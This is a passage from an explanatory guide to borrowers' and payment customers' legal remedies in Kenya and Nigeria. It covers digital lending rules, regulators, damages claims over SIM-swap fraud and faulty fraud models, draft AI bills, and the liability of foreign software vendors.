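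A complainant can reduce the risk by answering every letter from the office, asking to see the lender's response and asking for a hearing. It also makes sense to request an order to stop the messages and delete the data, separately from compensation. Nutrihealth still has to remove its camera, because the enforcement notice survived the appeal.

### Nigeria's 2025 lending regulations

The *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations, 2025*, issued by Nigeria's consumer protection commission (FCCPC), cover unsecured loans of cash, airtime or data made by digital means. They also apply to a vendor or partner that takes a share of the revenue. Regulation 7 gave existing lenders 90 days to apply for approval, and the commission later set a compliance deadline of 5 January 2026, according to Templars.

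The main duties towards borrowers are:

- **Charges.** The lender must disclose interest, repayment terms and all fees before the transaction, and send the borrower the contract terms immediately (regulation 17).
- **Requests.** Borrowers must actively ask for credit. Regulation 19 strictly prohibits automatic or pre-authorised lending and bars fees for products nobody requested.
- **Ability to repay.** Before lending, the lender must assess whether the borrower can repay "in a sustainable manner" (regulation 19).
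- **Data.** The lender must follow the Nigeria Data Protection Act and supply a statement of the customer's borrowing within 24 hours of a request (regulation 21).
- **Complaints.** The lender must resolve a complaint within 24 hours or, where that is impracticable, within 48 (regulation 22).

A company that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to ₦100 million or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is greater. Individuals and directors face penalties of up to ₦50 million, and directors can be disqualified for up to five years. The commission can also suspend a lender or revoke its approval.

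Suppose Emeka registers with a lending app on Monday 7 December 2026 but doesn't apply for a loan. At 9 a.m. the lender pays ₦15,000 into his account and tells him to repay ₦21,000 in a week. He shouldn't spend the money. At 10 a.m. he writes to the lender, refuses the loan, offers to return the ₦15,000 to an account in the company's name, and asks for a statement. The lender must send the statement by 10 a.m. on Tuesday and a final answer by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If it still demands the extra ₦6,000, Emeka sends the exchange to the FCCPC's lenders' task force and cites regulation 19.

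The regulations have important gaps. FCCPC (2025) presented them as an answer to harassment, but the word doesn't appear in them, and they don't specifically ban messages that shame borrowers. A victim can rely on the lender's general duty to behave ethically, but section 124 of the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 is stronger because it bans harassment in collecting payments. The ban on reading contacts, call logs and photos is in the application form, where lenders must confirm that their apps don't have access to them. A lender that confirms this falsely can lose its approval.

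The definition of "lender" also excludes banks and other institutions that the central bank (CBN) licenses. Several popular lending apps belong to microfinance banks, which can ask the FCCPC to waive registration. Customers of these apps should check the company's status before relying on the 48-hour limit.

A smaller defect is that the clause on directors' penalties refers to "Regulations 26.2(b)", but regulation 26 concerns consumer complaints and has no such paragraph. The drafters evidently meant regulation 27, and a court would probably read it that way, but directors facing a ₦50 million penalty would surely raise the error in their defence.

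### The court challenge

WASPAN, an association of companies that provide services over mobile networks, sued in April 2026 to stop Nigeria's digital lending regulations. Justice Ambrose Lewis-Allagoa of the Federal High Court granted an interim order barring the FCCPC from enforcing parts of them, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Court restrains FCCPC from enforcing digital lending regulations*. He later refused to lift the order before the full hearing, according to Vanguard.

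The FCCPC suspended the whole regime, including the parts not in dispute. In June, The Sun Nigeria's *FCCPC expands approved airtime lenders to nine amid ongoing court battle* (2026) reported four new approvals during the suspension. The commission denied granting them, according to Fabunmi's *FCCPC denies expanding Nigeria's licensed loan App list* (2026), so borrowers should check lenders against the commission's own current list.

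The judge dismissed the case on 20 July, holding that the FCCPC could regulate lending by telecoms companies but had no power to license them. The commission then announced that the regulations were fully enforceable again (FCCPC, 2026). WASPAN appealed on 21 July, arguing that requiring the commission's approval amounts to licensing (allAfrica, 2026, *Waspan Appeals Judgement Upholding FCCPC's Deon Regulations*). It also asked for an injunction until the appeal is over (Agbo, 2026, *WASPAN challenges FCCPC's digital lending powers at Court of Appeal*).

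WASPAN's argument has some force, because regulation 25 requires a digital lender to be "registered and licensed by the Commission". But the appeal concerns telecoms companies, which already have their own regulator. The FCCPC is the only regulator of ordinary cash-lending apps, so its approval of them looks safer from challenge. As of early December 2026, the appeal doesn't appear to have suspended the regulations. A borrower complaining about conduct between April and July should rely on the 2018 Act and the data protection law, which the order didn't affect.

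The dispute also showed that strict rules can cut customers off from credit. MTN, Airtel and Glo stopped offering emergency airtime credit in April because they weren't sure how the rules applied to them. Marketing Edge (2026) estimates that 40 million people a day had been using it.

The commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine under the 2025 regulations so far, but lenders have responded to them. Usim (2026), in *Instant loans shrink as new FCCPC rules tighten lending*, reports more checks and fewer approvals for high-risk borrowers, without giving figures.

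### Kenya's licensing rules

The Central Bank of Kenya (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations, in force since March 2022, are more explicit about debt collection than Nigeria's. They forbid lenders and their agents, including hired collection companies, from threatening borrowers, using obscene language, messaging a borrower's contacts over a late payment, or posting a borrower's details online. Lenders also can't report a default of KSh1,000 or less to a credit bureau.

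In December 2024, Parliament extended the licensing requirement to other lenders that take no deposits, such as buy-now-pay-later companies. The CBK's new regulations for this larger group are still in draft, so borrowers should cite the 2022 regulations.

### The affordability check

Neither the 2022 Regulations nor the data regulator's guidance puts a full duty on Kenyan lenders to check that borrowers can afford their loans. The draft Financial Consumer Protection Framework of March 2026 would do so. Lenders would have to confirm a customer's "ability to repay the credit without financial hardship", using reliable information on income, expenses and existing debts, and document the result. According to TechCabal, they would also have to consider restructuring or postponing a struggling borrower's debt before enforcing it. Like the rest of the framework, the affordability duty probably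 won't bind lenders until the CBK puts it into its own rules.

A credit score estimates the lender's risk, but the question in the draft is whether the customer can repay without hardship. Suppose a customer earns KSh20,000 a month, spends KSh17,500 on necessities and has always repaid on time. A model may correctly predict that she will repay KSh5,400 next month, but she has only KSh2,500 to spare, so she would have to skip meals or borrow elsewhere.

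Default figures are probably weaker evidence for the check than they appear. TechCabal reports CBK data showing default rates above 80% on loans under KSh1,000 and about 69% on loans of KSh1,000 to KSh5,000. These figures probably count the loans still on lenders' books, where bad debts build up while good loans are repaid and drop off. They can't be the share of new loans that fail, because at 80% a lender would have to charge KSh4,000 on a KSh1,000 loan to break even. If a lender makes 100 one-month loans every month and keeps the 7 that go bad on its books for a year, it will hold about 84 bad loans and 100 current ones, a default rate of 46%.

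Lenders can fairly object to manual checks because many customers have no payslip and checking expenses costs more than a small loan earns. Software can assess income from a wallet history as easily as it assesses behaviour, but it can miss debts to other lenders, which aren't all recorded in one place. For the smallest loans, a shared limit on each customer's total borrowing would probably do more good than a form about household spending.

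Failing to check whether a borrower can afford a loan should also reduce what the lender can collect. Nigeria's regulations don't reduce the debt in this case, so the borrower can report the breach and use it to negotiate, but still owes the money. A rule limiting the lender to recovering the principal would give borrowers a remedy and lenders a direct reason to check.

### Which regulator to choose

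Which regulator a borrower should contact depends on the result they want. Borrowers can write to two regulators on the same day, provided each letter asks for something that regulator can grant.

| What the person wants | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Stop messages to contacts and delete the data | ODPC | Data protection commission (NDPC) |
| Money for distress | ODPC, though lenders may now contest its power | NDPC or FCCPC |
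| Refund of a hidden charge | Competition authority (CAK) | FCCPC; CBN for a bank or microfinance bank |
| Cancel a loan never requested | Lender, then CBK | Lender, then FCCPC or CBN |
| Suspend the lender or withdraw its approval | CBK | FCCPC; CBN for a bank or microfinance bank |

For most victims of shaming in Kenya, the ODPC is the best place to complain first, because it has a ninety-day deadline and has compensated people who never borrowed. The CBK doesn't normally award compensation, but it can revoke a lender's licence, which is a greater threat to the lender than an award of KSh250,000. A complainant who wins at the ODPC can send the decision to the CBK for free as proof of a breach. Refused applicants who want a human decision have a separate right, covered in the previous section.

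In Nigeria, the FCCPC is usually the better regulator to approach first about a non-bank app, because its rules cover charges, data and complaints. The NDPC has imposed its best-known penalties on a bank and a pay-television company, not on lending apps.

### Do fines and app removals stop the abuse?

After Whitepath was fined KSh5 million in 2023, the ODPC upheld complaints against it by Owuor and Stephen Maina. TechCabal's *Kenyan digital lender Whitepath fined $2,000 for unlawful data use* identifies Whitepath as the operator of Instarcash and Zuricash. But in Arina's case the company behind Zuri Cash was Bestcash, and ODPC (2024) lists Instarcash and Zuri Cash separately among 40 digital lenders. It isn't clear whether Whitepath sold the Zuri Cash brand, shares it or runs both companies, so a regulator looking for repeat offenders could easily miss the connection.

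Compensation awards are also too small and too rare to deter abuse. By January 2026 the ODPC had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). That is about 2%, although the total covers every industry and includes open cases. At that rate, if awards average KSh200,000, each complaint costs a lender about KSh4,000 on average. If one in ten harassed people complains, the cost is KSh400 per person harassed. If harassing twenty people recovers one extra loan of KSh17,000, it brings in KSh850 per person, more than the lender expects to pay in compensation.

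With those invented but plausible figures, doubling every award would still leave harassment slightly profitable. Compensating 10% of complainants instead of 2% would raise the cost to KSh2,000 per person and make harassment clearly unprofitable. Compensating more complainants would therefore deter harassment more than increasing the awards.

Larger penalties are rarer still. The ODPC had issued 20 penalty notices by January 2026, according to Dawan Africa's *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). Kenyan law also caps them at KSh5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower. A lender with a turnover of KSh100 million can therefore be fined at most KSh1 million, while a Nigerian company of any size can be fined ₦100 million.

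Removing apps has a different weakness, because a lender can easily change its name, as Soko Lending did in Nigeria. Soko's app copied borrowers' contacts, and when one borrower's account held too little for a scheduled repayment, the company messaged those contacts about him. In August 2021 NITDA, the agency that enforced data protection rules before the NDPC existed, fined Soko ₦10 million, ordered it to stop the messages and put it under supervision for nine months. NITDA also reported that after it obtained a freeze on one of the company's accounts, Soko rebranded and told customers to pay into other accounts. In August 2022 the FCCPC told Google to remove certain lending apps from its store, according to Templars' *The FCCPC Guidelines on Digital Lending* (2022).

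The 2025 regulations address renaming more directly. A lender can register no more than five apps and must notify the commission of changes. It must also list the websites and installation files it uses, which helps to catch apps distributed outside the official stores. An approved list works better than a list of banned names, since a renamed app is unapproved from its first day. But the list protects only customers who check it or whose app store checks it. One company can still appear to be five competitors, because registering five apps costs only ₦2.6 million in initial fees.

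Cutting off payments should work better than removing apps. A lender can quickly rename an app, but to collect debts it still needs a bank account or a PayBill number, and the licensed provider has to know who owns that account or number. Soko got around one freeze because it had other accounts, so an order should cover every account that the company and its directors control. In Nigeria, bank verification numbers make those accounts easier to trace.

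Borrowers can help link a new app to an old one by including in their complaint the account or PayBill number for repayments, the collectors' phone numbers and the company name in the loan contract. These often stay the same when the app's name changes.

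## Claiming damages in court

Kenya's courts can award money, even though the High Court has doubted whether the data commissioner can. A court can also order a provider to pay the whole loss, however large, even if no regulator has acted. But the customer has to prove a legal ground, and some grounds require much more proof than others.

### What the customer must prove

Contract is often the simplest ground. A provider that holds a customer's money promises to pay it out only on the customer's instructions. If it debits the account without them, it has legally spent its own money and still owes the customer the full balance, however careful it was. But a provider that screens payments for fraud normally promises only reasonable care in doing so, so the customer has to show that it was careless. Contract damages cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract.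 A trader whose provider wrongly blocked her wallet could probably claim late fees on her rent, but not the lost profit from an unusually lucrative order the provider didn't know about.

Negligence always depends on fault, so the customer must prove that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the loss. The customer doesn't need a contract with the company, so someone who loses money from a bank account after a SIM swap can sue the phone company too. In Nigeria, the High Court in Abuja relied on negligence in *Abhulimen v Zenith Bank*, the case about a bank that didn't tell its customer about a restriction.

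Consumer law helps more in Kenya than in Nigeria. Kenya's Consumer Protection Act of 2012 requires suppliers to warrant that their services are of reasonable quality. It also lets a consumer cancel an agreement and claim damages after a false or unconscionable statement, without proving that the supplier meant to mislead. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) says discriminatory credit scoring may bring liability under the Act. Some regulated financial products are exempt, so an adviser should check the list of exemptions before relying on the Act against a bank.

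Section 136 of Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 goes further on paper, because it makes a supplier liable for damage from a defective service without mentioning fault. But section 65 of the Banks and Other Financial Institutions Act of 2020 exempts the services of institutions licensed by the central bank from the 2018 Act. The 2018 Act is therefore a good basis for suing a non-bank lending app but a poor one for suing a bank or wallet company.

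Data protection law gives harmed people a separate right to compensation. Under section 65 of Kenya's 2019 Act, the claimant must prove a breach of the Act and the damage it caused, which can be distress alone. The company is then liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Section 51 of Nigeria's 2023 Act lets people sue for injury, loss or harm from a violation but doesn't shift the burden of proof to the company. Both sections apply only if the company broke a data protection rule, for example by acting on a wrong record or refusing a human review. A payment to a mistyped number usually involves no such breach.

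Kenyans can also claim damages under the Constitution. Eleven Safaricom subscribers did so after someone took their betting histories and transaction records from the company's systems and passed them to outsiders. *Safaricom Ordered to Pay KES 9.9 Million Over Customer Data Breach* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the High Court awarded each of them KSh900,000. Justice Bahati Mwamuye found violations of their rights to privacy and dignity and of their consumer rights, and they didn't have to show financial loss. Each award was three times the KSh300,000 that the data commissioner gave the men whom Credit Watch had harassed. The harms differ, and another judge might award less, but the gap is a reason to consider court when a leak exposes sensitive records.

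### "The software made the mistake"

This defence fails against a contract claim for an unauthorised debit, because the provider's reasons don't matter there. It also fails where the duty belongs to the institution itself. In the subscribers' case, Safaricom blamed an employee who had exceeded his authority. The judge replied that the employee could act only because of weak controls, and that the company couldn't delegate its duty to protect the data. A company that is liable for an employee who disobeyed it should also be liable for software that did what the company set it to do.

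The defence has some force in negligence, because every fraud model makes mistakes and one wrong flag doesn't prove that the provider was careless. The customer needs to show more, such as ignored complaints, an alert nobody reviewed for weeks, or a threshold so low that nearly all the alarms were false. The provider chose the threshold, so it can't treat the resulting errors as an accident.

### "The PIN was correct"

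Mercy Wairimu Kariuki's case is the best answer to this defence. Fraudsters swapped her SIM on 6 February 2022. She reported it to Safaricom the same day, and a Safaricom shop restored her line on the 7th. By the next morning, the fraudsters had taken KSh4.4 million from her Diamond Trust Bank account through mobile transfers and Pesalink, keeping each day's total just under the bank's KSh2 million limit.

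The bank argued that its system had worked as designed because someone had entered the right PIN for every transfer. Justice Asenath Ongeri ruled on 18 June 2026 that a bank "cannot hide behind a customer's PIN" when the transactions are glaringly unusual, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan court holds banks, telcos liable over $34,000 SIM swap fraud*. She also rejected the defence that the transfers were within the daily limit, because the bank still had a duty to notice a rapid run of payments to unrelated people.

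Her reasoning applies only when there is something unusual for the provider to notice. A single payment of KSh3,000 at noon gives no warning. Customers who helped the thief do much worse. The Standard's *Safaricom not to blame for sim swap theft* reports the case of a customer who lost KSh21,000 after a caller posing as Safaricom staff kept her on the line for seven minutes and asked for her PIN. The magistrate's court dismissed her claim, the High Court did the same eight years after the theft, and she had to pay costs.

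Courts can also divide the loss between the provider and the customer. Safaricom was slow to block Ronald Kafwa's account, but he still had to bear KSh292,812 of his loss, according to KICTANet's *Ruling serves Safaricom dilemma over customer losses on M-Shwari platform*. A customer who was partly careless should still consider a claim.

### "The terms exclude liability"

Courts in both countries read these clauses narrowly, against the company that wrote them. A clause that excludes liability for "system failure" may not cover losses caused by staff who ignored a warning. Section 5 of Kenya's Consumer Protection Act voids terms that cancel the Act's guarantee of reasonable quality. Section 129 of Nigeria's 2018 Act bars clauses that excuse a supplier's gross negligence, though it has the same gap for banks.

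Nigerian bank customers have less protection. In *Kuda Microfinance Bank v Blessing*, for example, the online bank won largely because its terms allowed it to freeze the account. Kenya's 2014 payment regulations also leave room for such clauses. A claimant should therefore argue first that the clause doesn't cover what happened, and only then that it is unfair.

### "The vendor is to blame"

In Kafwa's case, Safaricom argued that NCBA, the bank that managed the M-Shwari savings and loan service, was responsible for the loss. The High Court still upheld the award, Nairobi Law Monthly reports. In Kariuki's case, each company argued that the other's failure had broken the link between its own conduct and her loss. Justice Ongeri found that each owed her a separate duty, so both had to pay.

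A customer who can't tell which firm failed should usually sue both, since each will then produce evidence against the other. The customer still has to prove that a firm is liable. In *Wachira v Safaricom Company Limited* (2024), reported by Kenya Law, a man complained that someone had registered a phone number under his identity card, borrowed with it and left him with a bad credit listing. The court refused to treat the borrowing as proof that Safaricom was liable. He might have had a stronger claim against the lenders, who lent without checking the borrower's identity, and against whoever listed the debt.

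The provider can recover what it pays from the vendor under their own contract, and the customer needn't wait for that dispute to end.

### Why automated harm is hard to prove

The provider holds nearly all the evidence. A customer sees a blocked account or a missing balance, while the score, the threshold and the log-in records are on the provider's servers.

The software may also have changed by the time the customer sues. Suppose a model blocks a payment in March and the customer sues in September, after the provider has retrained it twice. Running the payment through the September version proves little, because the March version may have weighed the same facts differently. The customer needs the March version's number, the data that went into it, its score, the threshold in force at the time and a record of when a person looked at the alert. A letter sent soon after the event should ask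 the provider to preserve these items. If the provider destroys them after receiving the letter, the customer can ask the judge to assume that they would have hurt the provider's case.

Section 167 of Nigeria's Evidence Act of 2011 lets a court presume that evidence a party withholds would be unfavourable to it. Both countries also place the burden of proving a fact on the party who has special knowledge of it, under section 112 of Kenya's Evidence Act and section 140 of Nigeria's. One example is how a provider's fraud model reached its result. The customer should first prove whatever an outsider can, such as the time of the report and the SIM record, because courts are unlikely to shift the burden for someone who offers no evidence.

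A court can order disclosure of documents before trial, but a personal data request is cheaper, so it makes sense to send one before filing and seek a disclosure order only for what the provider withholds. Screenshots and printouts need a certificate describing the device that produced them, under section 106B of Kenya's Evidence Act and section 84 of Nigeria's. Claimants often forget the certificate, and a provider's lawyer will probably notice if it is missing.

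Neither country has gone as far as the European Union. Under its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court must presume that software was defective if its maker refuses an order to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate a customer whose money went to the wrong person. Its disclosure rule would still suit Kenya and Nigeria, because it penalises a maker that refuses to disclose evidence and doesn't require the customer to understand how the software works.

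### Small losses and group claims

When software makes the same mistake for many people, they can recover more by claiming together. If a lender's system adds a KSh150 late fee one day early for 40,000 borrowers, they lose KSh6 million in total, but none of them will sue over KSh150. A single claim for all of them, costing KSh1.5 million, would leave each borrower KSh112.50 after costs of KSh37.50. Proof is also easier, since showing that the rule was wrong for one borrower shows it was wrong for all of them. The lender can then refund every wallet in an afternoon.

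Section 4 of Kenya's Consumer Protection Act lets a consumer sue on behalf of a class, whatever the contract says. Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules also let one person sue on behalf of many people with the same interest, and its Constitution allows petitions on behalf of a group. In Nigeria, High Court rules allow representative claims where the members of the group have a common interest and grievance.

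Group claims suit harm caused by statistical models less well than harm caused by fixed rules, because each refused loan or frozen account involves different data. A group could still ask one shared question, such as whether the provider reviewed its alerts at all. The eleven subscribers avoided this problem because the same leak harmed them all. Their case also shows that a group can be small. If a petition cost KSh1.1 million (an invented figure), each would pay KSh100,000 to seek an award of KSh900,000.

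### Small claims courts and ordinary courts

Both countries have a faster court procedure for small claims. Nigeria's differs by state, so the table gives the rules for Lagos. An adviser should confirm fees with the court, because they change more often than the other rules.

| Court | Cap | Filing fee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Small Claims Court | KSh1 million | Roughly KSh200 to KSh1,000 | Judgment due within 60 days of filing |
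| Kenya, magistrates' courts and High Court | KSh20 million for a chief magistrate, none for the High Court | Rises with the claim, and most claimants need a lawyer | Often years; over four for Kariuki, including the appeal |
| Lagos, small claims track of the magistrates' courts | ₦5 million | Modest, set by the state | Judgment due within 60 days |
| Nigeria, High Courts | None | Rises with the claim, and most claimants need a lawyer | Often years |

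Busy courts miss the sixty-day target, and an appeal can add far more time. In Kenya, either side can appeal from the Small Claims Court to the High Court, but only on a point of law.

The legal ground of a claim also affects where a customer can bring it. Kenya's Small Claims Court hears claims over contracts for services and over money that someone holds but should return, which cover most wallet losses. A claim for distress over misused data does not fit these categories well and belongs with the data commissioner or a higher court. Lagos's small claims track requires a formal letter of demand first and takes only claims for a definite sum, so a customer can recover a ₦40,000 double debit there but not unspecified damages for a wrongful freeze.

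The claimant should finish the complaints process first, including the appeal to the central bank in Kenya, and attach the outcome to the court claim. There is usually time for this, because a contract claim expires after six years and a Kenyan negligence claim after three.

### Is a loss of KSh12,000 worth a claim?

Chebet sells phone accessories in Eldoret. A thief swaps her SIM, and KSh12,000 leaves her wallet an hour after she reports the swap. The provider rejects her complaint, and her complaint to the central bank brings no result. She considers the Small Claims Court, where she can represent herself.

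Filing and serving the claim costs her KSh1,000, two trips to court cost KSh800, and two days away from her stall cost KSh3,000, for a total of KSh4,800. If she wins, she gets the KSh12,000 and her KSh1,000 back. If she loses, the court may order her to pay some of the provider's costs, say KSh5,000. All of these costs are estimates.

On these figures, she breaks even with a 54% chance of winning. At 75%, she gains KSh3,700 on average, and at 40% she loses KSh2,600. If the court hears her by video and she misses only one day's trade, her own costs fall to KSh2,500 and she breaks even with a 42% chance. If she hired a lawyer for KSh15,000, she would lose money even if she won.

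Chebet should file, because the time of her report and the SIM record make her case similar to Kariuki's and Kafwa's. If she had read her PIN to a caller, her chances would probably be well below half, and it would make sense to stop at the free complaint to the central bank. No one should sue over expenses alone. Chrisogonas Odero, a Kenyan living in the United States, claimed about KSh4,300 for a replacement SIM and its courier delivery after a SIM swap. He lost and had to bear the costs, according to The Standard's *US man who sued Safaricom for Sh4300 due to fraud loses case*.

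The main risk these sums leave out is an appeal. A provider may appeal over KSh12,000, as KCB did over KSh2,050, because the ruling would bind lower courts in later cases. But sending a lawyer to one hearing may cost the provider more than Chebet is asking for, so she should send a letter of demand with the completed claim form attached and give the provider a week to pay before she files.

### The liability clauses in the AI bills

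Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would not make any of this easier. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest*, 2026). The Senate's technology committee rejected it in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). On 4 December, Whitehead reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill (*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). It now looks unlikely to become law in this form.

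The liability clauses in Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 are criminal. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary, reproduces them, and none gives a harmed person a right to damages or changes the burden of proof. Under clause 35, deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment could bring a fine of up to KSh5 million, two years in prison or both. Breaking the transparency duties, or causing harm by ignoring the commissioner's ethical guidelines, could bring a fine of KSh1 million or six months in prison. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. A conviction would help a customer prove negligence, but the fine would go to the state. Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* reports that analysts also saw a gap on liability.

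Clause 26 would have helped claimants most. It would require providers and deployers of high-risk systems, including those in finance, to keep records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance for at least five years. A customer suing over a model that had since changed could then ask for the old records. But clause 35 doesn't list failing to keep them as an offence, so enforcement would depend on administrative fines that later regulations would have to create.

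Clause 28 puts the duty to offer human intervention on the "user" of an AI system, and the bill defines users to include people the system affects. Read literally, the clause would make a borrower who was refused a loan owe this duty to herself. A court could still make sense of it because the lender also counts as a user, but any new version should put the duty on the deployer.

Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill has got further, passing its second reading in the Senate in July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). A year later its sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, said it was at third reading, would become law within weeks and would apply to AI agents, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

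The bill would allow fines of up to ₦10 million or 2% of a company's annual gross revenue from Nigeria (Poddar, 2026, *Nigeria set to introduce AI rules to rein in fast-growing digital platforms*). Press accounts also describe online dispute resolution for consumers, but not a right to damages for harm that AI causes. The National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill 2025* (2025) lists clauses on automated systems that form contracts and on errors in electronic communications. A 2005 United Nations convention has a similar rule on errors, which lets a person withdraw a mistyped entry if the other side's system gave them no chance to correct it. If the Nigerian clause follows that model, it will seldom help someone who sent money to the wrong account, because banking apps show the recipient's name before asking for the PIN.

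## Holding a foreign vendor to account

A customer who sues a wallet company in Nairobi or Lagos may find that a foreign company wrote the software that caused the error. This seldom prevents the customer from recovering the money, because the local provider remains responsible for work it outsources. The customer can also sue the foreign company directly, but this is slow, and collecting the money can be harder than winning the case.

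### The companies behind one blocked payment

Suppose Safaricom's system wrongly blocks an M-Pesa payment. Safaricom is the only company in the chain that has promised the customer it will carry out payments. Its largest shareholder is Vodacom, a South African company that Britain's Vodafone controls. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, supplied the platform that Safaricom moved M-Pesa onto in 2015. Other providers buy fraud models from specialists such as the American company FICO, and a specialist may rent its servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google also distributes payment apps to Android phones.

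| Company | Its contracts | What the customer can hold it to |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, such as Safaricom | With the customer, the vendors and the app store | The payment service itself |
| Foreign owner, such as Vodacom | With the provider and other shareholders | Normally nothing, because shareholders don't owe a company's debts |
| Vendor of the platform or model, such as Huawei or FICO | With the provider or another company in its group | No contract, so only a claim under data protection law or in negligence |
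| Cloud host, such as Amazon | With the provider or, often, with the vendor | The same as for the vendor |
| App store, such as Google's | With the provider, and with the customer for downloads | The store's terms, which don't cover the payment |

Foreign companies are also involved in Nigerian mobile money and digital lending. Opera, a browser company based in Norway, founded the wallet company OPay, and the Chinese phone maker Transsion backs its rival PalmPay. Optasia, a Dubai company, has supplied the scoring for airtime credit on African phone networks, including in Nigeria.

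Each contract covers only one link in the supply chain. If a cloud host fails and a fraud model then blocks legitimate payments, the customer claims from the provider, the provider from the model's vendor, and the vendor from the host. Each company usually limits what it owes the next, so the amount recovered tends to shrink at every step.

### Why the provider remains responsible

The outsourcing rules in the Central Bank of Kenya's (CBK) 2013 Prudential Guidelines leave a bank's board responsible for work that a vendor does. Wallet companies come under the 2014 payment regulations. Their exceptions, for transfers correctly passed on to another provider and for some cases of customer fault, don't cover a faulty update from a software supplier. Safaricom might argue that its supplier counts as a payment provider under the Act's broad definition. But the supplier doesn't hold the money or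 pay it out, so a court would probably reject this.

The Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) put its vendor rules in section 6 of the Baseline Standards on anti-money-laundering software, which providers are still phasing in. A provider needs a written vendor policy that covers buying and changing the software, handling incidents and leaving the vendor. It must also ensure that vendors, including cloud hosts, follow the Standards. The CBN plans separate rules on third-party risk. Until it issues those rules, providers must take extra care to check whether a vendor can adapt its software to their needs and give them access to audit and validation data.

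These duties help a customer whose provider says only the vendor knows why a payment stopped. The Standards require the system to keep a tamper-proof record of every alert and what staff did about it, and the provider's own staff must be able to search that record. The CBN can penalise the provider and, where appropriate, individuals, but the Standards don't provide for penalties against vendors, so it is up to the provider to make its vendor cooperate. A provider also needs the CBN's approval before running its system through a shared service centre, and must document who is responsible for compliance, data protection and performance.

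Nigeria's rules for non-bank lenders go further. The consumer protection commission's (FCCPC's) *Digital, Electronic, Online, or Non-Traditional Consumer Lending Regulations* (2025), in force but under appeal, bar a lender from working with a partner until the commission has approved their service agreement. The agreement must set out borrowers' rights against each company, how the companies share risk, and what insurance or indemnity covers the lender's liability. The commission must also approve later changes. The regulations treat it as unfair for a loan contract to limit the lender's liability for negligence, so a lender can't copy its vendor's liability limit into the borrower's terms.

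The weakness is that under ordinary contract law, only the companies that signed the service agreement can sue on it, so the borrower, who didn't sign, has to ask the commission to enforce it. The regulations also cover a vendor only if it receives a "benefit" or a share of the revenue from the loan. A scoring company that takes 2% of each loan is clearly covered. One that charges a flat monthly fee could dispute that it is, although the fee is arguably a benefit.

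### The contract terms that decide who pays

Four terms in the contract between provider and vendor largely determine how much the provider recovers.

An indemnity is the vendor's promise to repay the provider for other people's claims. Many software indemnities cover only copyright disputes or data leaks, so they don't apply when a fraud model makes a wrong decision. The provider then has to prove that the vendor breached the contract, which is difficult if the vendor promised only reasonable skill and not a particular error rate.

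A liability cap limits what the vendor will pay, often to the fees for the past twelve months. Vendors usually also exclude "indirect" losses, and may argue that these include refunds to customers.

If a vendor deletes its logs after 90 days and the provider has no right to copies, the best evidence may disappear before anyone files a claim. A customer's request to preserve evidence should therefore cover the vendor's records too.

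The governing law and the forum determine where the provider must bring its claim. A contract under English law with arbitration in London is expensive to enforce, but Kenya, Nigeria and most other countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. A provider that wins can therefore collect abroad more easily than a customer with a court judgment, which is a good reason for the provider, rather than the customer, to pursue the vendor.

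### A mass error under a liability cap

Suppose a Kenyan wallet company pays a foreign vendor KSh12 million a year. A faulty update carries out 50,000 transfers twice, at an average of KSh3,000 each, so the senders lose KSh150 million. The company recovers KSh90 million from the recipients' wallets, but the recipients have already spent the other KSh60 million. The company refunds every sender and spends another KSh10 million on extra staff, so the error costs it KSh70 million.

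| Terms of the vendor's contract | Vendor pays | Wallet company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | KSh12 million | KSh58 million (83%) |
| Cap of three years' fees | KSh36 million | KSh34 million (49%) |
| Cap of one year's fees, with a separate uncapped indemnity for customers' losses | KSh70 million | Nothing |

The senders get the same refund in all three cases, because the cap binds only the company that agreed to it. The cap affects the senders only if that company can't come up with KSh58 million. Many smaller payment companies couldn't, and their customers would then compete with other creditors.

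The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to be careful. Under the first contract, the vendor loses KSh12 million at worst, so it has no financial reason to spend KSh15 million on testing that would prevent a KSh70 million loss. Vendors reply that a company earning KSh12 million a year can't accept unlimited liability and would have to raise its prices. That objection is fair for unlimited liability but weaker for a higher cap backed by insurance. Regulators could require caps to reflect how much customers might lose instead of how much the provider pays.

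### Reaching a vendor with no local office

Suing a vendor directly makes sense when the provider has collapsed or is unlicensed, or when the vendor misused the customer's data. Kenya's Data Protection Act covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, and Nigeria's 2023 Act has a similar reach. Under section 65 of the Kenyan Act, a vendor that handles data for a provider is liable if it broke a duty the Act places on such vendors or disobeyed the provider's lawful instructions. Negligence claims are harder to win because courts are reluctant to hold a supplier liable for purely financial losses to people it has no contract with. Claims against the maker of a customer's own AI agent are different because the customer has usually accepted the maker's terms.

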